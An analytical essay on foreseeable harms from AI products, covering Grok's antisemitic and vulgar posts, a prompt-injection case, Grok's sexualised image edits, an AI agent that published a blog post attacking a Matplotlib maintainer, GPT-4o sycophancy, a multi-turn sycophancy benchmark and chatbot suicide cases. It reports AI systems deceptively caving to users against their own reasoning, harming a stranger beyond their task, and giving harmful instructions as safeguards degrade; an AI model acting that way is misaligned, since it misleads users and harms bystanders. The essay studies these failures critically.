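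*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much of this was deliberate. It uses 609 screenshots of Luda conversations that people posted to a Korean fan forum while the service was running. Human annotators judged that 300 showed casual conversation and 309 showed users testing Luda in some way: 109 were technical tests, 70 probed its views on social issues, 59 tried to "tame" it or treat it as a girlfriend in a dating game, 51 involved hate speech or harassment, and 20 tried to extract private information. The share of tests among all Luda conversations was surely lower, since people post the striking ones. But people also copy the striking ones, so the forum is a reasonable sample of what spreads.

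Users can also make a system misbehave without clever wording or much malice. In February 2023 Microsoft gave selected people in 169 countries access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. GeekWire says a conversation with it left Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, too unsettled to sleep. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside the tone it had designed. The likely reasons, it said, were that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes reflected the tone in which people addressed it. Microsoft had not fully envisioned that people would use a search tool for "social entertainment". The problem was hard to see in the average rating, since 71% of the ratings on the chatbot's answers were favourable, but a tester could have found it by holding longer conversations.

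### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about the surname on a user's account. The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

Users contributed to Grok's antisemitic responses. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Another user asked a leading question about which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler.

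But xAI, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), mainly blamed instructions that its own software gave to Grok. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code change brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

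On this account, users supplied the hateful views and sometimes a leading question, and the instructions made Grok agree. The change in instructions can explain why Grok complied that day, but the presence of neo-Nazis on X can't, since they were presumably there the week before too. Musk's remark is therefore accurate but leaves out why Grok had become so compliant. It also doesn't cover every post, since Engadget and The Decoder both mention antisemitic replies that nobody had clearly prompted.

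xAI's explanation may be incomplete. The weekend before, the company had added a different line to Grok's published instructions, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that the antisemitic posts came after this change. xAI removed the line on the day of the posts, but did not include it among the three lines it blamed. Both sets of instructions may have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much.

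xAI had reason to foresee this. In May 2025 Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions, so the company knew how much a few lines of instructions could change Grok's replies. More than two years earlier, Microsoft had also reported that a chatbot that reflects its users' tone can respond in ways its makers did not intend. xAI could have run a simple test by giving Grok a few hundred hateful threads from X, with the old and the new instructions, and comparing the replies. Its engineers ran roughly this sort of experiment afterwards and had an answer within days.

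By xAI's account, nobody decided to bring the old instructions back, and people seldom test a change they don't know they are making. xAI can fairly be criticized, though, for letting a change in Grok's instructions reach the public without automatically triggering such a test.

### The 2026 cases

In March 2026, a trend spread on X in which people asked Grok for "vulgar" comments. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes replies full of profanity and racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* includes a post blaming Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, although an inquest had cleared the supporters in 2016. Another post mocked Manchester United over the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people.

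Users needed no tricks to get these replies from Grok. They asked for something vile about a group they disliked, and Grok wrote it and published it under its own name. According to Vibe 107.6, an X executive told British MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating. LBC reported that X had deleted many of the posts but had announced no change to Grok's protections against such requests.

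The case from August 2026 is closer to Tay. *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that users got Grok to publish inflammatory text they had written, including a false accusation against Musk and a call for violence against him. A post from Grok's account attributed this to a prompt-injection glitch. Prompt injection means planting text that a system should treat as material but treats as an instruction. The event was less exotic than the label suggests, because users had in effect found another way to make a company's bot repeat what they wrote, as Tay's users had done ten years earlier with "repeat after me". Bots on social networks normally read and quote what people write, and hostile users had turned this feature against a third person.

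### Are the users to blame?

Many of the people in these cases behaved badly, and most of the harm would not have happened without them. Makers can reasonably say that they did not write the question about Hitler. xAI has taken the argument to court. In July 2026 it sued a user over illegal sexual images he allegedly made with Grok, and according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Suing a Grok User for Damages* (2026), the company wants a permanent ban as well as damages. Masnick and Bode (2026) point out that people were already suing xAI over the same kind of image. Stanciuc's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (2026) describes a British claim that tests whether a developer is liable for such images when users generate them.

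Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the South Korean internet company Daum, took the opposite view about Luda. In a report archived by the AI Incident Database, he says that responsibility lies with the company that provided the service "rather than users who exploited the AI chatbot". This goes too far if it means that users did nothing wrong. Blaming users doesn't make the company less responsible. Drivers cause most car crashes, but car makers still have to design for them because crashes are a normal part of driving.

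There is good evidence that hostility toward chatbots is common. When Meta had crowdworkers judge messages that the public sent to BlenderBot 3, they rated 31% as bad, and 42% of those (about 13% of all the messages) as rude or inappropriate. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, users started most of the harmful exchanges, and the chatbots played along in 45% to 70% of cases. A third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbot, according to a survey reported in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). These figures overstate how many users are dangerous, because swearing at a chatbot is much less serious than trying to make it defame somebody. But if even one in 10,000 users were dangerous, a chatbot with 750,000 users would have 75 of them, more than enough to find a trick and post it.

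Scatter Lab did not dispute any of this. Kim said in the company's defence that it was "obvious and fully expected" that people would treat an AI in socially unacceptable ways, but that means the company can't claim to have been surprised. His better point, that keywords could never block everything, is true and is a reason not to rely on them.

Makers are not always at fault when an attacker succeeds, because a system that treats every user as an attacker is also a bad product. When Choi, Jeong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the intentions of Luda's users, it tended to mistake casual conversations for tests. A companion chatbot this suspicious would keep rebuffing people who only wanted to chat.

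The effort an attack takes seems a fairer guide to the maker's share of the blame. The maker has done a decent job if experts need weeks to get one bad reply, but has little excuse if a plain request is enough, as it was in March 2026. However, a trick that took one person a week to find may take the next person ten seconds to copy. Microsoft reassured Bing's users that provoking the chatbot took "a lot of prompting", but this protects people only until someone finds a shortcut and publishes it. Makers should therefore also consider how much effort later users will need once an attack has been shared.

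### Motive, target and method

Makers could have foreseen the motives in all these cases. Some people enjoy embarrassing a company through its product, some want to spread hatred, and some want sexual conversation with any chatbot. The targets were nearly as predictable. Luda had the persona of a young woman in South Korea, where sexism remains "endemic", as the scholar Leif-Eric Easley told DW. Tay and Grok both produced abuse about Jewish people. When a bot belongs to someone famous and divisive, somebody will try to make it attack its owner.

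The exact method of manipulation is usually much harder to predict. Scatter Lab could not have listed every euphemism in advance, and xAI probably could not have predicted which threads would lead Grok to praise Hitler. Methods are easier to predict when the maker has more or less built them in, as with a function that repeats what people dictate or a bot that writes abuse on request.

A developer that knows the likely targets of abuse but not the method can do more by checking what the system is about to publish than by listing bad requests, because a sentence that praises Hitler is the same whatever trick produced it. xAI said in July 2025 that it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it, yet eight months later Grok was publishing racist abuse about two religions. Either the check had gaps or it was no longer working properly. Such a check also depends on somebody knowing what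 will hurt people in a particular place. A team in California might not think to check for abuse about Hillsborough, which would occur to anyone from Liverpool.

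## Harm to people who never used the system

The families of the people who died at Hillsborough had no part in the request to Grok, but it posted the result where they could see it. A launch review that focuses on how a system treats its users can easily overlook people like them.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account throughout the making of a technology. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are everyone else affected by its use. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, have often considered the hospitals, doctors, nurses and insurers who work with the records, but thought too little about patients' privacy.

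Bystanders are usually indirect stakeholders, but some are direct stakeholders. A judge who reads a filing full of precedents invented by an AI tool is a direct stakeholder by this definition, because the judge is dealing with the tool's output. The judge is also a bystander, because the lawyer used the tool without asking the court. A designer who looks for bystanders only among indirect stakeholders will miss people who have to deal with output they didn't ask for.

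Friedman and colleagues also describe a study that shows why users' views can't stand in for everyone else's. Researchers pointed a camera at a public plaza and showed the live view on a large screen in an office, to test whether it benefited office workers as much as a window. People crossing the plaza appeared on the screen without knowing it, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether one person or millions would see the images. Men in the plaza were also more often concerned than men who had watched the screen, though the researchers found no such difference among women. If the researchers had asked only the men in the office, they would have underestimated concern among the men outside.

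### Why launch tests miss bystanders

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter about a former tenant, and the chatbot adds an invented claim about unpaid rent. The landlord, who wanted a damning letter, clicks thumbs-up. The next landlord turns the tenant away, and the tenant never learns why. If the chatbot was running a new model in an A/B test, the thumbs-up counts in that model's favour.

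A grader who reads the conversation may not notice anything wrong either, because the letter is fluent and does what the user asked, and the grader knows nothing about the tenant. Similarly, an edited photo of a woman in a swimsuit looks the same whether she is the user, a model who agreed to it or a neighbour who would be horrified.

The tenant also has no good way to complain. The chatbot's maker collects feedback through users' accounts, and the tenant may not have an account, let alone access to the landlord's conversation. Even a tenant who sees the letter may not realize that software wrote it.

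Limiting a release to a few users protects bystanders less than it seems to. If a company gives a new image editor to only 1% of its users, those users can still make pictures of anybody.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's driving software was still in development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. But the test already exposed everyone else on the road to the software's mistakes, as a launch would.

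The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times (Fortune, 2019). By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking system was designed to handle. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

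Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk. In an earlier report quoted by Fortune, the board wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In its final findings, the board wrote that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of the software's limitations, including its inability to classify a pedestrian crossing midblock and predict her path. The word "anticipated" suggests the board thought Uber had expected failures of this general kind.

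The failure was also foreseeable under the three-part test that Tay's critics could have used. Anyone can observe that people cross city streets outside crosswalks. Uber could have staged such crossings on a closed track and, if the software failed, kept the car off public roads or given it better brakes.

Uber's main safeguard was the operator. Uber designed the software not to use emergency braking to make a collision less severe, and relied on her to step in. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Video shows the operator looking down for a long time towards where she had put her phone, then looking up about a second before impact. The board found that her distraction was the probable cause, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

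But the board also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber should therefore have expected operators' attention to drift, and the board criticised the company for failing to adequately recognise this risk or develop effective measures against it.

Herzberg also contributed to the crash. She crossed where Arizona law prohibited it, and blood tests found drugs that can impair judgment. But a maker has much less influence over bystanders than over its staff or users. Uber could train its operators and give them rules, but it couldn't do that for everyone who might cross a road in Tempe, so the software had to cope with people who behave badly.

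People can also turn a fairly ordinary error into a dangerous one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weapons-detection system at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun in 2025. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. No human had to confirm the alarm before they responded. The school could have learned how often to expect false alarms by testing the detector's accuracy, but someone still had to ask what the police would do when one occurred.

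### Pictures of real people

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, put clothed photos of female classmates into a commercial "nudification" app. The resulting fake nudes spread through the students' messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues point out that the girls never used the app, and conclude that controls on users could not have prevented this. That slightly overstates the case, since a strict age check might have stopped the students, though it would not have stopped an adult with the same photos.

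Better testing would not have helped the girls, because the app did what its makers built it to do. Their testers would presumably have checked whether the nudes looked convincing. Anyone selling such an app knows that many of the people in the photos won't have agreed, so the makers foresaw this harm and accepted it.

Grok's image editor was a more general tool. From late December 2025, X users replied to photos of women by asking Grok to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group checked a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so the figure for children is extrapolated from only about 100 pictures. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced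 at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both estimates include images that may not have been edits of real people's photos, so the number of people wronged is unknown, though clearly large.

X first responded by restricting image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which did not protect women from harassers who subscribed. In mid-January it announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters then asked Grok to alter clothed photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. In their first round, 45 of 55 prompts produced sexualised images. Rival chatbots refused the same or similar requests.

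xAI could have run the reporters' test before launch, with a few staff as volunteers. It also had every reason to, since Almendralejo had been in the news more than two years earlier. Once the images were all over X, the company no longer needed foresight. It could see what people were doing with the editor, and by leaving it available it accepted at least some of the harm that followed.

EU lawmakers later added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. For an app like the one in Almendralejo, a ban makes more sense than requiring better tests. General-purpose editors are harder to regulate, because their makers can say the product is not meant for undressing people, and regulators will have to judge whether they did enough to prevent it.

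In July 2026, Meta drew criticism over consent that did not depend on the images being sexual. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into an AI-generated picture without notifying the person, who had to opt out to prevent it. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, reports that Meta launched the feature on a Tuesday and withdrew it that Friday, saying that it had "missed the mark".

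The people pictured had Instagram accounts but may never have used the image tool or heard of it. The complaint was mainly about consent, and the coverage doesn't identify anyone who suffered a particular injury. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), withdrawing consent did not remove pictures that people had already made.

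Meta told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. These restrict what a picture can show, but many critics objected to Meta letting strangers make any picture of someone who hadn't agreed. Meta could have foreseen this problem without a test, because it had chosen to make people opt out. It learned quickly how strongly people objected, partly because a Hollywood talent agency and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained within days, but most bystanders have no such organisation to complain for them.

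### An AI agent's attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, submitted a code change to the plotting software Matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the software, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice.

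The rejected code and the blog post were both public, so the attack is well established. It is less certain how much a person directed it. Someone who anonymously claimed to run the agent later said they had not told it to write the post, but outsiders can't check this.

Nobody had to approve this post before it went online, whereas a chat user normally sees a reply first and can decide not to share it. No user was there to rate the post either, and the person it harmed had never chosen to deal with the agent.

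It is also unclear who should have tested for this. One company trained the language model, other people wrote the free software that let it act as an agent, and the operator gave it instructions and access to a blog. Each could have tested their own part and still not seen how the combined system would affect a stranger.

Still, this kind of event was fairly easy to foresee. Maintainers reject code every day, so anyone building a coding agent could have it submit a change, reject the change and see what the agent does next. A rule that a human must approve any post about a named person would have prevented the attack, unless the human approved the post.

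### How much recorded harm falls on bystanders

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar archive to find out whom generative AI harms. Two of the researchers classified the incidents by hand. In most cases, the harm fell on people or organisations that had not interacted with the system.

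This doesn't mean that most ethical failures harm bystanders. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, many of which involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people). Many of these 198 were misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, rather than ethical failures. Excluding them might considerably change the share of harm that falls on bystanders.

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues examined 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found the opposite. In the vast majority, the victim was the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since a deepfake usually harms someone other than its maker, but the methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, and the two teams may have distinguished users from others differently.

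Hallucination, which a test of the model can reveal, was the most frequent cause of harm to people who had interacted with a system. Harm to everyone else came mostly from how people used the system. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mainly protect those who interact with it. To protect others, they argue, evaluators must also study how people use the system, and even that will probably not be enough.

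Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor. They coded each incident for the harm to the individual child, any wider harm, and the failure that most directly caused it. The most common individual harms were to children's dignity and identity (475 incidents) and to their psychological wellbeing (409), followed by harm to their autonomy (135) and their physical health (85). Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, about a third of the total.

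They attributed 779 incidents mainly to the way people designed, deployed or governed a product, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failures of the model and 59 to mishandling of data. If these figures are about right, a technically flawless model would have removed the main failure in only about 15% of the incidents.

The coding is only moderately reliable. Two researchers coded each incident independently, then settled their disagreements. Before they did, their agreement on a sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional.

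Some of the disagreement probably doesn't affect the totals much. For example, the coders had particular trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, but both count as misuse. Other distinctions seem more likely to change the totals. The researchers attributed the Almendralejo case to malicious use, but across all the sexual incidents they chose malicious use 100 times and "violation of contextual norms", which belongs to the largest group, deployment, 138 times. Another team might well have coded some of these incidents differently, making misuse look more important and deployment less so.

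We also can't tell from the study how many of the children were bystanders, because the researchers did not record who suffered the harm. The data include both the girls in Almendralejo, who never used the system that harmed them, and a boy who died by suicide after talking constantly to a companion chatbot for months, but the codes don't distinguish between these cases.

### What companies told their investors

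A company's financial filings may offer evidence of the risks it foresaw. US securities rules require registered companies to disclose material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before an AI incident.

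Researchers gathered 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had suitable filings from before and after the incident. In 950 of these cases, or half, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. It disclosed the risk both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in seven.

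Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, which include security weaknesses, false output and unreliable performance. They covered only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information that the public relies on, and concentration of power. These figures include risks that companies disclosed only after the incident. Without those, the shares were 62% and 1%.

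In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a user, a student, to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its filings before or afterwards.

Companies left out the type of risk in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. Harm to society probably affects many people who never used the system, although these categories don't separate users from bystanders.

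We cannot tell from these omissions whether anyone at the companies foresaw the harm. Even if Alphabet's engineers had predicted exactly what would happen to the Turkish sites, the company would have had no reason to tell investors unless the damage could cost it a significant amount of money. Allmendinger and colleagues add that a single incident may be too small to matter financially to a company of Alphabet's size.

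Disclosure is also weak evidence of foresight. Almost half of the valid matches between incidents and filings rely on a general sentence about the company's AI, which a lawyer could write without talking to an engineer. The share of incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at predicting harm, but they could have produced the same fall by adding more general warnings. They seldom seemed to respond to particular events. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

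The study has other limits. The language models may have misread some incidents, although their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The researchers also had to exclude companies that did not file with the securities regulator. One of these was OpenAI, which they link to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet.

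The filings are better evidence about incentives. In 42% of fraud incidents, the company's filings did not disclose that type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because victims bear the losses, which rarely reach the company, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Bystanders often bear the losses too, because they can't take their business elsewhere and may not know whom to sue.

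To find out what staff foresaw, an outsider would need the company's records from before the launch, such as the list of harms its reviewers considered. The safety board could judge Uber's handling of the risk because it investigated the company's design decisions, policies and training, but it did so only after Herzberg died.

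## Harm that builds up through repeated use

A chatbot can harm someone without sending a reply that a reviewer would object to. Suppose a woman tells it every evening about a quarrel with her sister, and each time it takes her side. Each reply might be kind and reasonable on its own, but after three months of hearing no disagreement from anyone, she may have stopped speaking to her sister.

A system's safeguards can also weaken over long use, until the system sends a reply that any reviewer would reject. Testers who stop after two or three messages will miss it.

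Harm can also build up through data. If a system changes how people behave, and its maker then uses that behaviour to train or grade it, the system may pass every check while its results drift away from what anybody wanted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The public record of what OpenAI knew before this launch is unusually detailed. The company published two accounts within about a week of withdrawing the update, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

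For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals that score a model's replies during training. The clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher training data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

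For example, suppose an honest reply earns eight more points of reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by three. An engineer who tests any one change alone will see the honest reply still ahead by five points, but with all three changes the flattering reply scores one point higher. Each test would have given some warning if it had recorded the size of the gap and not just which reply scored higher.

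OpenAI made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and gave the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. One member told reporters that it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

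It is unclear how specific this warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem without formally including it in the review.

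OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because users had reacted positively to it, and later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, the model validated people's doubts and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

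OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The version OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained of sycophancy in "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The version that became notorious was fully live for only a few days, so people who had long, delusional conversations with ChatGPT in the spring and summer of 2025 were mostly talking to other versions.

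### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI had a good deal of evidence about sycophancy before 25 April:

- Its own Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and a researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021.
- A test was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own but had not finished it.
- In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.
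- OpenAI and MIT had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

OpenAI did not know how many disturbing conversations there were, partly because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material.

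The flattery was foreseeable by the three-part test applied earlier to Tay. The evidence existed, a sycophancy test would probably have found the problem without hindsight, and OpenAI could have held back the update. It is less clear that the most serious harm was foreseeable, because a tester can't tell from a reply that overpraises a café how many people will lose touch with reality. But some staff had worried about that too. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. After the deaths, she said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", referring to memos and arguments from years earlier.

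### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models still give way to users who keep pushing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a language model playing a user who is confidently wrong and never gives in. Each conversation starts with a question that contains a false claim or a stereotype. If the model under test corrects it, the simulated user objects in a single sentence, choosing from 24 tactics and responding to the model's last reply. The conversation ends after 25 turns, or earlier if the model asserts the user's claim as its own view, which Tang and colleagues call a collapse.

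In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and kept to this until turn 12, when it agreed with the user despite describing agreement as a lie in its written reasoning. Across the models with visible reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave in, so not knowing the correct answer explains at most some of these cases.

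The table gives the share of 100 conversations of each type in which the four commercial models had collapsed.

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

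A tester who stopped after five turns would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes. In 2% to 8% of conversations, the model never gave the right answer, and the figures for false claims include these conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which may have affected its own result, but a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

These numbers show what happens when somebody keeps arguing, as a person with a delusion may well do. They don't estimate how often this happens, since few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with models softening their position, which happened in 44.3% of the turns that used one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found that all three models it tested were more sycophantic after several rounds of a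 user's wrong opinion than after one.

Cheng and colleagues found that models also approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical (summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). It is less clear how much this changes what people decide. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the reverse.

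A version that the researchers made more sycophantic weakened this effect, but still did not push people further apart than having no chat. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, which is evidence against the idea that users always reward more flattery. The researchers also sent the participants' opening messages to 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

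This is good evidence against the strongest fears about everyday advice, but it provides little evidence about long-term use. Participants made one decision at a time, mostly about matters that didn't affect their self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to discount the flattery they are used to. If so, a sudden increase in flattery, like the one in April 2025, is more dangerous than a steady level because users have not yet adjusted to it.

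### Companion and advice chatbots

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. A 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III, started using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out his mother's account, which the court had to treat as true at that stage of her lawsuit. She alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media.

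In his last exchange, he asked the character he loved what it would say if he could come home right away, and it asked him to come. Read alone, the reply could be from anyone whose partner is late home from work. Someone who had read the earlier messages would have known that he had called his world cruel and said he was meaningless in it.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that no single turn in such a relationship needs to cross a safety threshold, so checks on individual outputs cannot catch this case. That seems right about the last exchange and his growing dependence, but too strong for the case as a whole. The complaint also describes sexualised exchanges with a child and characters that insisted they were real people, including one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. The app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds at the time, and a tester posing as a young teenager could probably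 have found much of this in an afternoon.

The complaint also alleges an early warning in 2021, when Google, citing its safety and fairness policies, declined to release a chatbot that Character.AI's founders had built there. According to Tech Justice Law, a legal group that brings such cases, the complaint calls the boy's death the predictable result of months of manipulation, but no court has ruled on that claim. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle this and similar cases without admitting liability. Character.AI had already announced a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. Lawyers for the families worried about how suddenly losing access would affect children who had come to depend on the characters.

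Safeguards that work at the start of a conversation can fail later. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The chats of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, seem to follow this pattern. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and eventually gave him practical instructions, a reply any reviewer would have rejected. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies that its products were responsible for his death.

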